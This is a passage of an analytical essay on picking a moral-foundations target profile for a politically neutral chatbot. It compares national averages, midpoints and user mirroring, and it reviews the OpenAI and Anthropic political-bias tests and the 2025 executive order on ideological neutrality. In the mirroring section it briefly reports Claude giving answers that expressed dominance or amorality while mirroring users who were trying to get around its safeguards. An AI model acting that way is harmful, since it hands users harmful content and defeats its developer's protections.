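The full profile is even more balanced. Its simple distance is 1.249 from the liberal average and 1.244 from the conservative one. Its squared Mahalanobis distance from each average, calculated with the Norwegian variances and correlations, is about 2.0. The Norwegian average is slightly liberal when measured by the gap, but about equally far from the liberal and conservative averages by both distance measures.

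This closeness to the middle is partly luck, and the data aren't good enough to say which side of the midpoint Norway is on. The Norwegians answered in September 2021 as members of a web panel with slightly too many highly educated people. The Americans were volunteers at a psychology website about a decade earlier. The translation could also matter. If the Norwegian wording lowered purity scores by 1.5 points out of 30, which is less than a third of the standard deviation among Norwegians, correcting for it would move the Norwegian gap below the American midpoint.

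The average Norwegian's position between the two groups is more secure. To match American liberals' gap, the average Norwegian would need binding scores about 0.9 points lower on every item, which is probably too large a difference to attribute to translation.

Norwegians also disagree with one another, which an average doesn't show. The published standard deviations and correlations imply that individual gaps have a standard deviation of about 0.75 points. If the gaps are normally distributed, about 12% of Norwegians have a wider gap than the average American liberal, and about 8% have a narrower one than the average American conservative.

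The profile doesn't show where Norwegians stand on policy either. Norway has higher taxes and a larger welfare state than the United States, yet its average profile is close to that of American moderates. A target profile that looks centrist to Americans could therefore come from a country whose economic policies many of them would call left-wing. The calculation also doesn't compare the profile with those of Norway's own left and right.

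### Overlap, policy and reasons

Another objection to the colleague's argument is that liberals and conservatives overlap. Suppose the developer sets care at exactly the liberal average. If scores are normally distributed with the same spread in both groups, a conservative is less likely than a liberal to have that score by a factor of

exp(−d²/2)

where d is Cohen's d. On the relevance items at Project Implicit, d for care is 0.65 and the factor is 0.81. In a sample with equal numbers of each group, about 45% of the people with that care score would be conservatives. On the agreement items for purity, where d is 1.34, the figure is about 29%.

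A score typical of liberals is therefore also the score of many conservatives, and having it doesn't make a model liberal. But the scores still correlate with politics. People with unusual scores for their side balance one another out in a population, whereas a chatbot may give the same weight to care in millions of conversations. A small lean could matter more in a chatbot than in a person if it affects the chatbot's answers.

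Sharing a value that one party holds more strongly doesn't commit anyone to that party's policies. In the abortion debate, one side speaks of harm to the fetus and the other of harm to the woman. Two people who give care equal weight can take opposite sides on abortion because they disagree about the facts or about who counts morally. The developer could raise a model's care score without choosing a position on abortion.

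This objection is weaker for items that are close to policy. For example, a developer who trains a model to the maximum equality score on the MFQ-2 has taught it to endorse equal incomes, which is an answer to an economic question.

The developer may also have non-political reasons for a target. Fisher and colleagues discuss a version of this idea, neutrality of justification, which requires justifying a principle without assuming that one conception of the good life is superior. They accept that this may be possible among people who share certain basic values, such as tolerance.

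Some reasons pass this test better than others. If Kirgis is right that companies' preference for honesty lowers their models' loyalty scores, a company can defend the result by saying that users of every political view need truthful answers. A developer who sets purity at zero on the grounds that impure acts harm nobody is judging purity by whether it prevents harm, which is the concern of the care foundation. Someone who believes that an act can be degrading without hurting anyone would reject that reason. The developer may be sincere and not be thinking about elections, but the reason depends on an answer to the moral disagreement that the questionnaire measures.

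### Candidate targets compared

The table compares several targets with the YourMorals averages. The default is the average of the 15 models that Costa and colleagues tested without a persona.

| Target | Gap | Distance from liberals | Distance from conservatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 1.92 | 1.1 | 2.3 |
| Norwegian average | 0.94 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Liberal–conservative midpoint | 0.86 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
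| A score of 3 on every foundation | 0.00 | 2.3 | 0.3 |
| Each user's own profile | Varies | Varies | Varies |
| Any score between the two groups' averages | −0.12 to 1.84 | 0 to 2.5 | 0 to 2.5 |

Keeping the default can still favour a political side, since this default is closer to liberals' profiles. Fisher and colleagues argue that taking no action implicitly favours the stronger side. Here, taking no action keeps whatever lean the training produced. The developer can fairly say that she didn't choose that lean, at least until she measures it. After that, keeping it is a decision. She may have good reasons to keep it, since steering can damage a model and the lean may not affect its answers. Defaults also differ widely between models, so the claim that hers already leans left needs evidence from her own model.

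A national average has the advantage of coming from a survey, so whoever sets the target can't adjust the numbers to suit themselves. But they still choose the country. An average that is central in Norway may look one-sided in Nigeria, and most countries have users who differ greatly from the national average.

The midpoint between the liberal and conservative profiles is the most direct answer to a complaint that the model favours one side. But it can change when either group's views change, even if the model and its users stay the same. If conservatives came to care more about purity, for example, the target purity score would rise.

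In these data, a score of 3 on each of the five foundations is almost exactly the conservative average. A target with equal scores therefore treats the foundations alike but is not neutral between political groups.

Steering a model toward each user's own profile avoids giving everyone the same answer. Fisher and colleagues call this reflective neutrality and compare it to a therapist repeating a patient's thought back to him. They contrast it with uniform neutrality, which requires the same response whoever is asking, so a model can't fully satisfy both.

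Mirroring a user also requires his profile. Asking him 30 questions is slow, and guessing from his politics or background risks the exaggeration that Smith-Vaniz and colleagues found in models playing conservatives. Mirroring can reinforce what a user already believes, or reflect values that the developer would not accept. Smith-Vaniz and colleagues describe an Anthropic analysis of more than 700,000 conversations with Claude that found some answers expressing dominance or amorality. Anthropic attributed these answers to Claude mirroring users who were trying to get around its safeguards.

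**A range** would accept any score between the liberal and conservative averages and correct the model only when it falls outside. This requires less steering and makes fewer claims about the right answer, but the result depends on where the model starts. The default in the table is too high on care and fairness and already within the range on the other three. Lowering care to 3.68 and fairness to 3.76 brings it inside, with a gap of

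(3.68 + 3.76) / 2 − (2.53 + 2.55 + 1.95) / 3 = 1.38

That is still much closer to the liberal gap than to the conservative one. A model that started on the conservative side would stop near the conservative edge of the range, so a range limits how far a model can lean without bringing it to the middle.

For a public chatbot in the United States, the midpoint is the easiest fixed target to defend against the complaint that it favors liberals or conservatives. A user who wants a different profile could still ask for one. A company that serves many countries has no equally obvious choice.

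### Averages and pluralism

A target profile is a list of averages, and a model can match an average without representing the people whose answers produced it. Suppose half of a population answers 1 to an item about obedience and the other half answers 5. The average is 3, so a model that always answers 3 matches it, even though nobody in the population gave that answer.

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, define three other ways for a model to serve people who disagree:

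- An **Overton-pluralistic** model presents every reasonable answer. Asked about obedience, it would explain both views.
- A **steerably pluralistic** model can faithfully adopt a perspective that someone specifies, such as a moral tradition or the views of a group.
- A **distributionally pluralistic** model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does. It would answer 1 half the time and 5 half the time.

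None of these needs a single target profile, but each leaves the developer with a similar decision. The first requires her to define "reasonable", and a poor definition can give weak views the same standing as strong ones. The second requires her to decide which perspectives to allow. The third requires her to choose a population, and Sorensen and colleagues ask whose answers a general model such as ChatGPT should match. The third premise still applies to their approaches, although they show disagreement that an average would hide.

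Fisher and colleagues also think complete neutrality is impossible, partly because a model that is neutral on average may still take a side in a particular answer. They propose eight partial substitutes. Some apply to a single answer, where the model can, for example, refuse, avoid the question, present all reasonable views or label the bias. Others apply to a whole system or to the whole market, where differently biased models could offset one another.

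They also tested which of these substitutes models already use. GPT-4o presented several views on 99.3% of political opinion questions. DeepSeek's R1 took a side without acknowledging it on about 21%, and Llama 3.3 on about 8%. GPT-4o also labelled the responses, and human annotators agreed with its labels 75% of the time in a small sample, so modest differences between models may not be reliable.

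The researchers had to decide which questions were political. They expected a model to answer questions based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights directly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet presented several views on 68.8% of them, which counted against it. This scoring assumes that human rights aren't a matter for balance, which is a moral judgement, though one many people would share. A developer who sets a minimum for care makes the same kind of judgement.

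### How companies measure political bias

OpenAI and Anthropic have each published their own tests, which measure how a model handles political questions rather than what moral values it reports.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic has five questions, ranging from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. One immigration question calls border enforcement racist, and another describes an invasion. GPT-5 thinking graded the responses from 0 (no bias) to 1, based on five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, giving a personal political opinion, covering only one side and refusing without a good reason.

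The worst scores for two older models were 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Charged liberal questions biased the models' answers more than charged conservative ones did. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's real responses showed signs of political bias, but most real conversations aren't about politics, so the figure is weak evidence of how ChatGPT handles those that are. Even the reference answers, written as examples of objectivity, did not score 0.

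Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) uses 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. For example, one request is for an essay in favour of a Democratic health policy, and the other is for an essay in favour of a Republican one. The main measure, even-handedness, is whether the two responses are equally helpful, detailed and well supported.

| Model | Even-handedness |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
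| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the grading. It agreed with GPT-5 on 92% of individual pairs, while human graders agreed with each other 85% of the time in a similar task. But Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that the graders differed most on Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair even-handed when one response was polite but didn't do what the user had asked. Two graders given the same instructions can therefore apply different standards of equal treatment.

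A model can be even-handed without having a balanced profile. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94% on the paired requests, but its individualizing–binding gap in the tests by Costa and colleagues was 0.33, much closer to the conservative average than to the liberal one. Similarly, a good debating coach may have strong political views and still help both teams equally well.

Anthropic also trains Claude's character. The traits it rewards include answering so that nobody could identify Claude as conservative or liberal, and respecting "traditional values and institutions alongside more progressive viewpoints". The first trait concerns whether people perceive Claude's answers as correlating with a political side. The second comes close to a target for the authority foundation, though without a number. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no agreed definition of political bias and that different measures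 might give quite different results.

Both tests focus on American politics, and the scores are for 2025 models that their makers have since followed with newer ones.

Researchers can also measure neutrality by asking users. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes a study in which Andrew Hall and two coauthors found that users overwhelmingly saw some of the most popular models as left-leaning. A small change to the prompt made many models' answers seem more neutral, and more users trusted them. Users' perceptions matter to companies, but they can be wrong, because an accurate answer may look biased to someone who expected a different one.

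### The federal rule on ideological neutrality

The United States government has its own definition of neutrality in Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), which President Trump signed on 23 July 2025. The order requires language models that federal agencies buy to be truthful and ideologically neutral. Developers may not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" in a model's outputs unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them.

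The order is mainly about intent. It doesn't set a score for neutrality or name a population whose views a model should match. It cites diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of ideological dogma but gives no example from the right, so critics can argue that the definition itself takes a side.

The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) tells agencies how to apply the order. Since 11 December 2025, they have had to include the two principles in new contracts for language models. They had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies and give staff a way to report violations. Vendors must supply at least their acceptable use policy, a summary of the model or system, guidance for users and a way for users to send feedback. Agencies can also ask for the results of bias tests, such as tests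 that use pairs of prompts on political topics. National security systems are exempt, although the memo encourages agencies to apply it to them where practicable.

Agencies were applying the memo in 2026. The Department of Energy (2026) issued guidance in May telling its purchasing staff to include the principles in all new solicitations and orders for language models. The memo expires on 11 December 2027 unless the Office of Management and Budget extends it.

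The ban on intentional encoding may not cover a liberal default that the developer never intended. But if she deliberately steers the model to the midpoint, she has intentionally encoded something, and a critic could call the midpoint ideological. The order lets vendors comply by disclosing their instructions, specifications and test results, so she could publish the target profile, the population and measure behind it, and her reasons for choosing them.
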